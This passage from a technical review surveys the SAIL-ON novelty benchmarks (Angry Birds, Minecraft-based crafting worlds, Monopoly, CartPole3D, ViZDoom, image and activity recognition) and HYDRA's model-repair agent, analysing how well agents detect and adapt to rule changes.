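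The Adapt agents fail almost completely on relations and environment because they rely on the testbed's trajectory planner, which converts a target into a release point using the ordinary game's physics. The planner gives the wrong answer when the slingshot moves or gravity reverses. NAPPING can change which target the agent selects, but it cannot correct the planner. On inverted gravity, Random passed 3% of tasks, more than any other agent, presumably because it picks release points without the planner. These results don't show whether the same learning method would succeed if it could also revise the planner.

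The color change was the easiest for agents, and DQN Offline passed 65% of the tasks without learning anything new. An agent therefore does not always have to adapt when the solution path changes, because its trained network may already choose a suitable shot in the altered level.

The results also varied by scenario. In tasks with several forces, DQN Adapt passed only 11% of the later tasks and Relational Adapt 16%, while people passed 87%. In rolling tasks, the two agents passed 59% and 60%, and people passed 88%.

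### Detection by design

NovPhy's developers acknowledge that their design makes detection trivial. The old solution stops working when the novelty begins, so an agent only needs to notice that it has started to fail. The developers left out trials in which the same solution works before and after the change because they were mainly interested in adaptation.

The agents that had to detect novelty used this kind of monitor, which raised an alarm when the pass rate changed by more than a set amount. The team tried several settings for each agent and reported the one with the highest detection rate, which should have inflated the results. Even so, Datalab and Eagle's Wing correctly detected only 45% of trials. Monitoring for failure is simple only if the agent usually succeeds before the novelty appears. If it already fails many normal tasks, a run of bad luck looks like a novelty, and a real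 novelty may barely change the pass rate. Pig Shooter had the lowest detection rate because its direct shots usually produced the same result before and after the change.

People could also often see the novelty before they fired, since a pink block, a fan or a slingshot on the wrong side is visible as soon as the level opens. People took slightly longer to detect changes that they could discover only by shooting. Their average delay was 1.19 tasks for the stronger updraft and 1.14 for magnetism, but exactly 1 for inverted gravity. NovPhy's near-perfect human detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well people would detect a subtle change that leaves their usual solution intact.

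The detection rates of people and agents are also not directly comparable, because agents had up to 40 normal tasks in which to raise a false alarm and people had at most 4. If the chance of a false alarm were 2% per normal task and every permitted length of the normal phase were equally likely, a person would avoid false alarms in about 95% of trials and an agent in 68%. This difference could explain some of the gap in the table, but not all of it.

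### What the human scores establish

Volunteers with little experience of Angry Birds solved most of the puzzles within four attempts, so the tasks with a moved slingshot or inverted gravity were solvable, even though the agents scored zero on them. The volunteers' results also show that a player can recover from these changes with very few examples.

It is less clear how much of the human advantage comes from being better at adapting. People have lived with wind, magnets and falling objects for decades, so a fan added to the game is already familiar to them. Inverted gravity is a better test because nobody has lived under it, and people still passed 92% of the later tasks. But an adult can use general knowledge, which none of the 11 agents had, to work out that everything now falls upward.

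The procedure also gave people an advantage, because the evaluators reset each agent after every trial, while volunteers remembered earlier ones. By the fifth or sixth trial, a volunteer could expect the game to change after a few levels, and being asked after every task whether they had noticed a novelty was a further hint. The learning agents had advantages too, since they trained on the relevant normal tasks beforehand and were told when the change occurred. The human sample was small for such a detailed comparison, with 470 trials spread over 40 pairings, or about 12 for each.

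The human data offer some evidence on whether noticing a change helps a player cope with it. When Air Turbulence pushed harder in the single-force puzzles, some people never noticed but performed about as well as those who noticed, because the new shot differed only slightly from the old one. When it pushed down instead of up in the rolling puzzles, players had to adjust much more, and those who missed the change did significantly worse. In five of the 40 pairings, people who took longer to detect the novelty also had lower pass rates in their last two tasks, with correlations between −0.6 and −0.7. Late detection may have caused the later failures, or weaker players may have been both slower to notice a change and worse at aiming.

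## Crafting worlds and gridworlds based on Minecraft

Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas built SAIL-ON's PolyCraft testbed on Minecraft, a video game in which players collect blocks and craft tools and other items from them. An agent in PolyCraft has to carry out a plan of roughly 60 actions, whereas an Angry Birds level ends after a few shots. A change to one object can disrupt many of the plan's steps. Other researchers wrote lighter gridworlds for quicker experiments, and one group turned recorded PolyCraft games into a benchmark for novelty detection.

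### The pogo-stick task

The Texas team first modified Minecraft to teach chemistry and materials science, adding more than 5,000 materials, items and machines. Goss, Steininger and colleagues (2023), in *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)*, describe the version for AI agents. In its main task, an agent must craft a pogo stick. It starts in a field of 30 by 30 blocks with unbreakable walls, five trees and a crafting table, and it has to:

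1. chop down trees for wood
2. craft the wood into planks, sticks and a tree tap
3. place the tap on a tree that is still standing
4. collect rubber from the tap
5. craft the pogo stick from sticks, planks and rubber.

According to *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021), this is hard because the sequence of actions is long and because materials are so scarce that an agent that wastes them may be unable to finish.

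The Texas team later added more rooms, traders the agent must deal with, and rivals it must avoid. The tasks are typically turn-based, according to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, so the world doesn't change while an agent plans its next turn. In a second task, which resembles a maze game, the agent finds an object in one of four rooms and carries it to a target in another. Goss and colleagues trained neural networks on screenshots from 618 layouts of this maze, and the resulting agent succeeded in about 94% of tests on layouts it had not seen.

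An agent gets information about the world only by requesting it. One command returns a text description of the surrounding blocks, the agent's inventory, and the positions and actions of other agents. Another returns a screenshot. Every command has a cost that roughly reflects the action's complexity. Teleporting ten blocks has ten times the cost of walking one block, and crafting has a higher cost for recipes with more ingredients. A game ends when the agent succeeds, gives up, runs out of time or exceeds a total cost of 1,000,000.

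Agents use a separate command to report novelty, with an optional confidence level. In some trials, a field in the simulator's replies shows whether the novelty has begun. In others, the field reads "Uninformed", and the agent has to detect the change itself. Evaluators can therefore test adaptation separately from detection.

The team published 547 scenarios for the two tasks. Each scenario has three variations with 100 games per variation, which gives researchers 164,100 games for training and testing.

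### When to ignore an axe

Some PolyCraft novelties, such as fences around the trees, block the agent's usual plan. Others help the agent, such as a new tree species that it can harvest more efficiently. The Texas team also added a supplier who assists the agent and a thief who hinders it.

In PolyCraft, an agent that starts with an axe should use it, but an agent that has only the recipe should not craft one. Musliner and colleagues explain that an axe reduces the effort of breaking trees into logs, but crafting one takes more effort than it can save in a game.

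The right choice shows up in the action costs but not in the win rate, because an agent can make its pogo stick either way. The example also shows why detecting an axe is not enough, and why an agent that always tries the new tool can do worse than one that never notices it.

### NovelGridworlds

Minecraft normally runs at 20 ticks per second, and an agent can send one command per tick. At that speed, 4 million actions of reinforcement learning would take about 56 hours. Goss and colleagues reached about 550 ticks per second on a desktop computer, which cuts the time to about two hours. The speed was only about 73 ticks per second when the agent requested a screenshot in the default format at every tick. A gridworld avoids the time spent rendering a 3D game.

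*NovelGridworlds* (Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, 2021) presents a gridworld based on Minecraft. It uses OpenAI Gym, a standard Python interface through which an agent sends an action and receives an observation and a reward. The environment also returns a cost for each action so that planning agents can look for plans with a low total cost. The world is a flat grid, 10 by 10 by default, with four crafting tasks, two for a bow and two for a pogo stick.

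The harder pogo-stick task keeps much of PolyCraft's structure. One log makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks. A tree tap takes five planks and one stick, and the pogo stick takes four sticks, two planks and one piece of rubber. The agent needs five sticks in all, so it must make two batches, using four planks. The tap and pogo stick take another seven planks, so the agent needs 11 planks in total, which requires three logs and leaves one plank over.

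The environment comes with 12 novelties, which change objects, their attributes, or the agent's actions. Goel and colleagues label each as beneficial, detrimental or irrelevant. Breaking a block might yield two items instead of one, or a useless spring might appear on the ground. In the most disruptive case, the environment shuffles the effects of actions, so that "turn left" might move the agent forward. The designers compare this to a hacked system that has to find a way to recover. They ran a planning agent and a reinforcement learning agent as baselines to show that the environment does not favor one approach.

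### NovGrid and the effect on the best solution

NovGrid, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, has no crafting. It is a layer of software around MiniGrid, an existing collection of small grid mazes with doors, keys and lava (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, *NovGrid*, 2022). The experimenter chooses an episode, and from then on NovGrid builds the maze with different rules. In the mazes that *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) illustrates, the agent cannot see the change and discovers it only by running into the new rule. These mazes therefore avoid a weakness of NovPhy, where people could often spot the novelty before firing a shot.

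The 11 supplied novelties differ in whether they affect objects or actions, and in whether they change a single property or a relationship. Balloch and colleagues also divide them by their effect on the best solution:

- **Barrier:** The best solution becomes longer. A door that needed one key now needs two keys at once.
- **Shortcut:** The best solution becomes shorter. A door that needed a key now opens without one.
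- **Delta:** The best solution stays about as long, but the agent has to do something different. A door that opened with the yellow key now needs the blue one.

Under the original definition of a delta novelty, the best solutions are "the same" before and after the change, which cannot be literally true if the agent needs a different key. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023), which uses NovGrid for its experiments, clarifies that the new solution takes different steps of similar length and complexity. In the 2025 text, the classification instead depends on whether the best solution has become more or less complex "for a given agent", so the same change could be a barrier for one agent and a delta for another.

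Barrier and delta novelties are easier to detect than shortcut novelties because they usually make the agent's old behavior fail. After a shortcut novelty, an agent can keep fetching a key for an unlocked door and succeed every time. A monitor that watches for failures would miss the change, so the agent has to explore even though nothing seems wrong.

Balloch and colleagues tested one baseline agent on one novelty. They trained it for 500,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in a 6-by-6 maze with two keys and one door. They then changed which key opened the door. The agent's performance fell to 0.0531, compared with zero for an agent acting at random. After one more episode of learning, it reached 0.22. Its reward leveled off at about 0.8 after about 300,000 further steps.

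The first 500,000 steps covered just under 2,000 episodes. At the same average episode length, recovery would have taken about 1,200 episodes, far more than the 100 games in a PolyCraft series. The designers present this agent as a lower bound because it can adapt only by continuing to train.

### NovelGym and its four agents

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is a crafting gridworld for planners, learners and hybrids of the two. It can generate a planning model in PDDL from the configuration file that defines the world, and it can expand a learning agent's sets of inputs and actions to include new ones that a novelty adds. Researchers can create some novelties by editing only the configuration file, and they can combine several changes into one novelty. Traders and a rival can share the grid with the agent.

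Of the 12 supplied novelties, eight are detrimental, three are "nuisance" changes meant not to affect the task, and one is beneficial. The team tested five of them on a simplified, 13-step pogo-stick task. Two of the four agents were hybrids that followed a plan and started reinforcement learning only when an action failed. The other two used transfer learning, continuing to train a network already trained on the ordinary task for 4 million steps. One agent of each kind also had a curiosity module, which encourages exploration. The table shows the number of steps each agent needed to adapt, averaged over ten runs.

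| Novelty | Hybrid | Hybrid with curiosity | Transfer | Transfer with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees break only with an axe | 68,160 | 71,040 | 114,240 | 169,440 |
| The trader deals only from one cell away | 96,480 | 102,720 | 350,880 | 227,040 |
| Fences surround the trees | 66,400 | 69,120 | 701,760 | 854,400 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 252,000 | 263,520 | 127,200 | 372,960 |

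The hybrids adapted faster than the plain transfer agents to three of the four novelties, but their solutions were less efficient, since their time to complete the task rose by more than the transfer agents' did. The exception was the fire, which the agent must find a bucket of water to put out before it can craft. Goel and colleagues write that the hybrids adapted faster on every novelty, but their table shows that the plain transfer agent learned to deal with the fire in about half the time the hybrids took.

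All these figures are large by SAIL-ON's standards. A game lasts at most 400 steps, so the fastest result in the table, 66,400 steps, took at least 166 games. The measure somewhat overstates how long agents take to adapt, because an agent counts as adapted only after doing well over five blocks of 4,800 steps, so no agent could score below 24,000. Even so, the designers conclude that their best methods need more practice than a robot could usually get.

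The beneficial novelty was a chest containing every ingredient for a pogo stick. The hybrids never opened it because their plans still worked, and Goel and colleagues left those results blank on the grounds that the chest "is not a novelty" for such agents. This is questionable under their own definition, which counts as novel anything an agent has not experienced and cannot derive from what it knows. The hybrids had never encountered a chest, and they missed an opportunity by ignoring it. Opening the chest could replace most of the 13 steps, but the transfer agents finished only about three steps sooner than before, so they seem to have exploited it only partly.

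The axe also works differently in each environment. It makes trees easier to cut in PolyCraft, doubles what the agent gets from breaking things in NovelGridworlds, and is required to break any tree in NovelGym. An agent's result on "the axe novelty" in one environment therefore doesn't predict its result in another.

### NovelCraft: finding new objects in recorded games

*NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a system can spot something new in a cluttered scene. Researchers usually test visual novelty detection on photographs of single objects, leaving some classes out of training to serve as novelties. The objects are large and centered, which makes the task easier than it would be for a moving agent. For NovelCraft, the team recorded a Tufts University agent playing the pogo-stick task in PolyCraft, with a 256-by-256-pixel image and a text description of the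 world at each step.

The dataset has 53 modifications. Two of them, the fences and the new tree species, come from the Texas team and affect play. The other 51 are added objects, such as anvils and jukeboxes, that don't affect the task. The fences and three of the objects count as normal because they appear in training, and the rest appear only in validation or testing. The test set has 440 episodes with a novelty. Of their 20,988 images, only 3,530 remained after the removal of those in which the new object filled less than 1% of the picture.

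Five standard methods did poorly at detecting novelty in single images. When the team set the alarm threshold so that 80% of alarms would be correct, the best detector caught under 3% of novel images. When they set it to catch 95% of novel images, the best detector raised false alarms on 78% of normal ones. Which method did best also depended on the measure. NDCC, a specialized novelty detector, was best overall at ranking novel images above normal ones, but a simpler autoencoder, which flags images it reconstructs badly, had fewer false alarms at the 95% setting.

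A second test covered whole episodes and only the changes that affect play, including the supplier and the thief. The team hid the names of new objects in the text descriptions so that a program couldn't detect a novelty just by finding an unfamiliar word. On the overall measure, where chance is 50%, a detector using images scored 81.6%, one using text 81.5%, and a combination of the two 85.2%. With the threshold set so that 95% of alarms were correct, the combined detector caught 75% of the novel episodes after an average of about 13 frames. The image detector caught 66%, and the text detectors 5%.

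The team also tested whether software could sort images into five known and five new classes. The best method correctly sorted 84% of images from known classes but only 42% from new ones. It often confused new objects with the standard scene, presumably because most of each picture was the same.

### What each environment can test

| Environment | Suitable systems | Other agents present | Main gap |
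|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCraft | Planners and learners, using text or images | Traders, rivals, helpers | Slow for learning from screenshots |
| NovelGridworlds | Planners and learners | None in its four tasks | No changes in other agents' behavior |
| NovGrid | Mainly reinforcement learners | None | No changed goals or rewards |
| NovelGym | Planners, learners and hybrids | Traders and a rival | No changed goal for the tested agent |
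| NovelCraft | Detectors and classifiers | Only in the recordings | No way to act on a novelty |

Balloch and colleagues exclude changed goals, which they consider closer to lifelong and multitask learning. NovGrid can move the goal square, but the objective is always to reach it. NovelGridworlds and NovelGym also define novelty as changes to the world and its actions, with no category for a new objective. SAIL-ON's agents kept their own goals too, as Musliner and colleagues note. NovGrid has no other agents, so it cannot test the program's "goals" type of novelty either.

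NovGrid also keeps the number of actions and the format of observations constant, which makes it easier to use with an ordinary neural network, whose inputs and outputs have a fixed size. An existing action may have a new effect, but the agent never gains an additional action, whereas agents in the crafting worlds can, as with the jump in NovelGridworlds or the chest in NovelGym.

### Do hand-made changes resemble real surprises?

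A critic could object that all these novelties are small puzzles, because the designer leaves a solution nearby and real surprises don't come with one. When the crafting table is on fire, there is a bucket of water, and when the trees are unbreakable, there is an axe or a portal. *NovPhy* raises a related objection, that neither the gridworlds nor NovelCraft are based on physics, which an agent in the real world has to deal with.

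Feeney and colleagues reply that they chose a virtual world for its structure, not its resemblance to any one application. The pogo-stick task requires planning far ahead, dealing with helpful and hostile agents, and choosing among many combinations of actions. They describe their benchmark as an early step and expect the platform to grow. Goel and colleagues suggest generating novelties automatically in future, which would reduce dependence on a designer's imagination. For SAIL-ON as a whole, Holder and colleagues rely on hidden novelties and tests in several domains.

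A task with a long plan and scarce resources guards against artificial novelties better than secrecy does, because even a simple change can have consequences several steps later. Hiding a fence from an agent's developers does not make it more like a real obstacle, and designers in every domain may still prefer neat, solvable changes.

The objection also weakens good results more than bad ones. An agent that needs hundreds of games to get past a fence is unlikely to cope with a messier novelty. But an agent that gets past the fence quickly may only have found that breaking unfamiliar objects tends to work, and doing so was one of the last-resort rules in the OpenMIND planning agent.

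## Monopoly, CartPole, ViZDoom and the image and activity tasks

Monopoly was one of SAIL-ON's five interactive tasks, along with Angry Birds, Minecraft, CartPole and the shooting game ViZDoom. The program also had two perceptual tasks, image recognition and activity recognition, in which the agent labels data and cannot act. Evaluators have more trouble telling whether a novelty made any difference in Monopoly than in a crafting game, because a good Monopoly player can lose to the dice or to a rival's luck. The outcome of a crafting game depends mostly on the agent's own plan.

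### GNOME, the Monopoly simulator

Researchers at USC's Information Sciences Institute built the Monopoly testbed, GNOME (Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments). *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes the version they demonstrated in late 2020. Four players move around a board of 40 spaces, buying property and charging each other rent, until all but one are bankrupt. In the program's trials, the agent being tested played against three opponents that followed hard-coded strategies. Two of the first three teams to enter agents relied on techniques such as probabilistic reasoning and planning instead of reinforcement learning.

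The evaluators kept their own novelties hidden, but the public demonstration included examples that show how a simple change can alter the best strategy:

- **Class:** The game gains one to three extra dice. With two dice, a player on Park Place can roll two ones and land on Boardwalk next. With three dice that move is impossible, so owning both properties brings in less rent, and railroads become a better investment by comparison.
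- **Attribute:** Every property turns green except those in one color group. Only two monopolies are now possible instead of eight, so a player has to collect railroads or try to get the small group that kept its color.
- **Representation:** Each of the two tax spaces stretches over five positions. A player may now pay the $200 tax several times in one lap and should keep more cash in reserve. If a property stretches in the same way, a player should instead pay a high price to own it.

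### How chance and opponents obscure a novelty

An agent can see an extra die on the first roll, but it has to count the results of many rolls to detect a biased one. If a die shows a six a quarter of the time instead of a sixth, it takes about 180 rolls for the expected surplus of sixes to reach three standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If the bias is half as large, it takes about 720. An agent that doesn't know what to look for must also monitor many statistics, which makes false alarms more likely. If it tests 100 independent statistics at that threshold, the chance that at least one crosses it by luck is about 24%.

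Chance affects the scores too. In *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023) ran a reinforcement learning agent in GNOME against three identical opponents. Over 20 runs of 10,000 games each, the agent won an average of 6,943 games per run, with a standard deviation of 46. Independent games with a 69% chance of winning would produce almost exactly that spread. Over the 31 novel games in a 40-game tournament, the same randomness would give the agent's win rate a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

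Bercasio and colleagues also tested novelties of their own, separate from the program's hidden ones. When every player received $1,000 for passing Go rather than the usual $200, the agent won about 20% fewer games. When every player lost $500 for passing Go, it won about 5% more. Both rules treat the players equally, but extra cash presumably keeps weak players out of bankruptcy for longer. An agent could detect either rule by checking its bank balance, but the $500 charge raised its win rate by only about three percentage points, and it would have to play more than 800 games for that difference to exceed two standard errors.

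An agent's score also depends on its opponents. GNOME's builders found that one of their rule-based players could do worse on average when a second copy of it joined the game, while a weaker player did better. Some novelties can prevent anyone from winning. For example, if only Boardwalk and Park Place keep their color and two different players own them, neither owner will usually sell. The $200 that players collect each lap then tends to keep them solvent indefinitely.

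### CartPole in three dimensions

Washington State University built CartPole3D, in which the cart moves on a flat surface surrounded by walls while balls fly around it. At each step, the agent pushes the cart forward, backward, left or right, or does nothing. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, and the score is the fraction of those 200 steps for which the pole stays balanced. The agent receives positions and velocities, not images. The baseline agent, a deep Q-network trained for 500,000 steps, averaged 0.8 in the environment without novelty.

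The balls act as other agents, so evaluators can change their number, size or stickiness (an agent novelty), make them attack the cart (an action novelty) or make them coordinate (an interaction novelty). *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) reports a blind test of these types and of relation novelties. One group designed the agent, and a group at another organization designed the novelties and ran the test. Each type had three difficulty levels, with 30 runs per level.

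Their agent uses a copy of the simulator to look one or two steps ahead, and chooses the push that best keeps the pole upright and avoids the balls. To detect novelty, it tracks 64 quantities, including positions, velocities and the differences between predicted and actual states. For each quantity, the designers took the 100 most extreme values from 3,000 ordinary runs and fitted a Weibull distribution, which statisticians also use for rare events such as floods. For a value $x$ above the location $\mu$, the probability of novelty is

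$$W(x) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{\xi}\right]$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. The agent adds up these probabilities at each step, compares their distribution over the episode with that of ordinary episodes, and accumulates the evidence from one episode to the next. This last step prevents a single collision from setting off an alarm.

| Type of novelty | Trials correctly detected | Agent's score | Baseline's score |
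|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Actions | 100% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Relations | 3% | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Interactions | 1% | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The agent raised no false alarms. When the designers replaced the Weibull distributions with normal ones, the detector raised false alarms in 28% of agent-novelty trials and 23% of action-novelty trials.

Boult and colleagues say that the system detected nearly 100% of the "non-nuisance" novelties. That figure leaves out novelties they class as nuisances, which by definition must leave the agent's performance about the same, so it doesn't count the system's failure to detect almost every relation and interaction novelty. SAIL-ON's detection metric would count those misses. The system may have missed the interaction novelties partly because its designers misunderstood the term. They had assumed that "interaction" meant collisions between the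 balls and the cart, and later suspected that it meant the balls' effects on one another. Their detector combined the data from all the balls, so it could not pick up such patterns.

Detection did not help much with the attacking balls, which were too fast for the cart to avoid. The "hard" attacks did more damage, so the agent detected them sooner, after about 4 episodes compared with about 15 for the "easy" ones. However, it scored only 0.32 on the hard attacks, compared with 0.63 on the easy ones.

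### ViZDoom

ViZDoom is a research version of the 1993 shooting game Doom. Washington State's testbed adds enemies, health packs, ammunition and traps. The agent can move in four directions, turn 45 degrees left or right, shoot or do nothing. Its performance is the fraction of the time limit left when the game ends.

Bercasio and colleagues trained Washington State's baseline agent on 100 ordinary games, after which it won 991 of 1,000 games without novelty. They used a program to generate candidate changes in T-SAL, picked promising ones by hand and added them to the game. They then ran the agent for 1,000 games with each of the six novelties below. They did not assign types to individual novelties, but the changes on a timer fit the environment type, and those that the player's movement triggers are closer to events.

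| Closest type | Novelty | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The player loses 1 health point every 7 turns | 52.6% |
| Environment | The player loses an ammunition clip every 40 turns | 46.0% |
| Environment | The game turns the player 90 degrees every 3 turns | 39.8% |
| Event | Moving to a new position costs 1 health point | 31.5% |
| Event | Rotating costs 2 health points | 0.4% |
| Event | After each rotation, the game turns the player another 15 degrees left | 0.0% |

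The baseline agent lost every game with the last novelty, even though aiming was still possible. A right turn now rotates the player 30 degrees and a left turn 60, so the player can face 12 directions instead of 8. However, these results overstate how fragile the agent is to changes in general, because the developers were looking for novelties that would greatly change its win rate and could revise any that did not.

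### Recognizing images and activities

In a perceptual task, the agent classifies photographs or videos. A novelty might be a class missing from the agent's training data, or a change in how the camera records a familiar class.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, described an experiment on unfamiliar classes in a 2024 talk. The experimenters trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and then mixed in images from the other 20. They compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen novel image a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. According to Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, two methods that looked for images far from the familiar ones in the network's internal features did no better than guessing, with scores of 0.51 and 0.44. The best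 method scored 0.72. It used the network's logits, which are its raw scores for each class:

$$\ell_k(z) = \sum_j w_{jk}\, z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is how strongly the image activates feature $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is how much that feature counts toward class $k$. The method flags an image as novel if even its highest logit is low. Dietterich thinks this works because a network learns to detect features of familiar classes, and a novel object activates fewer of them. A network that hasn't learned about elephants would find one novel because its head doesn't resemble anything familiar, not because it has a trunk. To test this explanation, he and a colleague blurred the objects in photographs and found that the highest logit came mostly from features the object itself activated. If he is right, the method would miss some kinds of novelty. A network trained on elephants would still classify one with wings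 as an elephant, because the wings don't remove any familiar features.

Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2024), in *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, studied learning over time as well as detection. They combined three releases of Kinetics, a collection of labeled videos of human activities, into a benchmark with 718 classes and about 700,000 videos. A system first learns 409 activities. It then receives ten further batches, each of which mixes known activities with 14 to 46 new ones. For each batch, the procedure is as follows:

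1. The system labels every video without help, marking unfamiliar activities as unknown.
2. It ranks the videos by how much it wants a person to label them.
3. The evaluator reveals the labels for none, half or all of the videos, depending on the experiment, in the order the system requested.
4. The system updates itself and labels the batch again.

Prijatelj and colleagues also measure how quickly a system reacts within a batch. Let $u$ be the fraction of the remaining videos that pass between the first novel video and the first alarm, and let $v$ be the fraction of the novel videos that pass in that time. The reaction time is their harmonic mean:

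$$T = \frac{2}{1/u + 1/v}$$

If the alarm comes after 10 of 100 remaining videos and 4 of 20 novel ones, then $u = 0.1$, $v = 0.2$ and $T \approx 0.13$. $T$ does not mean quite the same thing as SAIL-ON's detection delay, because the system in these experiments receives the whole batch at once and can use later videos to judge earlier ones.

It is also hard to define a new activity. Some videos labeled "brushing hair" in the first Kinetics release were labeled "combing hair" in a later one, although the videos had not changed. *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of action recognition, notes that kicking a soccer ball to pass and kicking it to score could be one activity or two. Prijatelj and colleagues also point out that the large outside datasets used to pretrain networks may already contain the supposedly novel activities.

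### Probing the world or asking for labels

According to Holder and colleagues, one lesson of the program was that interactive and perceptual tasks are fundamentally different. An agent in an interactive task can look for information and decide when to stop exploring and use what it has learned. To test whether turning now works differently, for example, a ViZDoom agent can turn once and check where it is facing. It gets feedback by acting, though it may lose health or time during the test.

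A video classifier cannot move the camera for a better view or have the person on screen repeat a movement. It can group similar unknown videos under a provisional label such as "unknown 1", but someone else must supply the name of the activity, such as ironing hair. Without labels, it may also be unable to detect a drop in its accuracy. This rules out the simple method used by the agents in NovPhy, which checked for a fall in their own success rate.

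Scheirer saw several hints that researchers might still reconcile the two kinds of task. A mobile robot has to both recognize objects and act on them, and game-playing networks have learned to choose actions directly from screen images. He also pointed to predictive coding, in which a system predicts its next input and learns from its errors. Another hint was the theory of novelty he had co-written in 2021, which measures dissimilarity through an agent's observations. His suggested designs for the two kinds of task also start the same way, with the agent extracting information, detecting novelty and working out what kind it is. A classifier then adds the new class to its model, while an acting agent revises its plan.

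The case for a shared approach is stronger for detecting novelty than for adapting to it. Prediction errors can reveal a change in a video or a game, but only an agent that can act can test its explanation of the change by acting. Prijatelj and colleagues' ranking step narrows this difference because the classifier selects which videos to have labeled, which gives it some control over what it learns. However, it can select only from the videos it has, and a person must label them.

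A shared design would also need to represent images, game states and other data in the same form. Scheirer said no such universal representation existed. He mentioned possibly converting everything into a single format, such as a spectrogram, but expected this kind of approach to reduce but not eliminate an agent's dependence on its domain.

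## Agents that find and repair errors in their planning models

An agent can tell from a prediction error that something has changed without knowing what changed. Several SAIL-ON teams built agents that try to find out by looking for errors in their own planning models. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic method. The agent measures how far events diverge from its model's predictions, searches for a change to the model that accounts for the difference, and then plans again with the corrected model.

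### Predict, compare, repair

Planning agents have long dealt with failure by replanning, or computing a new plan from the current situation. This works after bad luck but not after a change in the rules, because the new plan relies on the same outdated model. For example, an agent whose model has the wrong gravity will miss its next shot even if it replans.

Repairing a planning model resembles model-based diagnosis, a field that began with finding faults in machines. Diagnostic software for a circuit compares the measured voltages with those the circuit's design predicts, then looks for a small set of broken components that would explain the difference. In SAIL-ON, the agent had to repair its own description of the world.

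Suppose an agent drops a ball and measures how far it falls. Its model is

$$d = v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where $v_0$ is the initial downward speed, which the agent assumes is zero, and $g$ is gravity, which it assumes is 9.8. The model predicts a fall of 4.9 m after one second, but the ball falls 6.0 m. The agent can remove the mismatch by changing either number.

| Model | Fall after 1 second | Fall after 2 seconds |
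|---|---|---|
| Original ($g$ = 9.8, $v_0$ = 0) | 4.9 m | 19.6 m |
| Stronger gravity ($g$ = 12) | 6.0 m | 24.0 m |
| Downward push ($v_0$ = 1.1 m/s) | 6.0 m | 21.8 m |

Each of the two repairs changes one number, so a preference for small changes does not favor either. The agent can choose between them with a measurement at two seconds, when their predictions differ by 2.2 m.

More measurements of falling balls will not always show the agent which repair is correct. If its measuring instrument reads 22% too high, the ball will also appear to fall 6.0 m and then 24.0 m, and the readings will match the stronger-gravity model at every other moment. To find the real cause, the agent would have to measure something that isn't falling, such as a table of known length. But if it only needs to predict its instrument's readings as things fall, either repair is good enough.

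### HYDRA

The Palo Alto Research Center's HYDRA follows this method closely. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent, whose designers include Johan de Kleer, a pioneer of model-based diagnosis. The team wrote HYDRA's models in PDDL+, which can describe continuous motion as well as single actions. The Angry Birds model combines observations, such as each pig's position, with background assumptions, such as a gravity of 9.8 and 10 life points per pig.

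PDDL+ models are deterministic, so HYDRA deals with ordinary randomness by replanning. In its PolyCraft model, for example, a tree always yields the maximum number of logs, and the agent makes a new plan if it gets fewer.

After executing a plan, HYDRA simulates the same plan in its model and compares the two sequences of states. The inconsistency score is

$$C = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_i \gamma^i \,\lVert s_i^{\text{observed}} - s_i^{\text{predicted}} \rVert$$

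Here $|\tau|$ is the length of the observed sequence and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Later differences count less because small measurement errors accumulate over time. In CartPole, the distance between two states depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle. For Angry Birds, the designers used a different formula, with 50 points for each pig whose survival the model predicted wrongly, plus the error in the bird's maximum height. They set the threshold for action by hand, at 0.009 for CartPole, 10 for Angry Birds and 2 for PolyCraft.

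If the score exceeds the threshold, HYDRA searches for a repair:

1. It starts with the unchanged model.
2. It tries every permitted adjustment, each of which raises or lowers one number by a fixed step.
3. It simulates the old plan in each adjusted model and recalculates the inconsistency.
4. It continues from the candidate with the best combination of low inconsistency and few adjustments.
5. It stops when the inconsistency falls below the threshold.

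The designers decide which numbers HYDRA may adjust. CartPole has 14, including the cart's mass, the pole's length and gravity, while Angry Birds has three and PolyCraft has four. In CartPole, if the cart's mass rises from 1 to 10, the correct repair takes nine steps of 1, and there are about 50 million repairs of up to nine steps. A "focused" version of the search adjusts only one number, always in the same direction, which leaves 252 possible repairs. The general search took 19 seconds to deal with the heavier cart, and the focused search took 1.34 seconds on average.

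Mohan and colleagues justify the restriction with an argument from diagnosis that, if faults occur independently, a single fault is far more likely than two at once. The restriction fits SAIL-ON's trials, which introduced only one novelty at a time, but an adversary could change several things together.

| Task | Change | Effect at first | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Cart ten times heavier | Score falls to about 40% | About 100% in as few as 6 episodes |
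| CartPole | Pushes two or four times stronger | Score falls by 80–90% | Full recovery within a few episodes |
| Angry Birds | Stronger gravity | Birds fall short, and the success rate drops sharply | Recovery by the 21st novel game |
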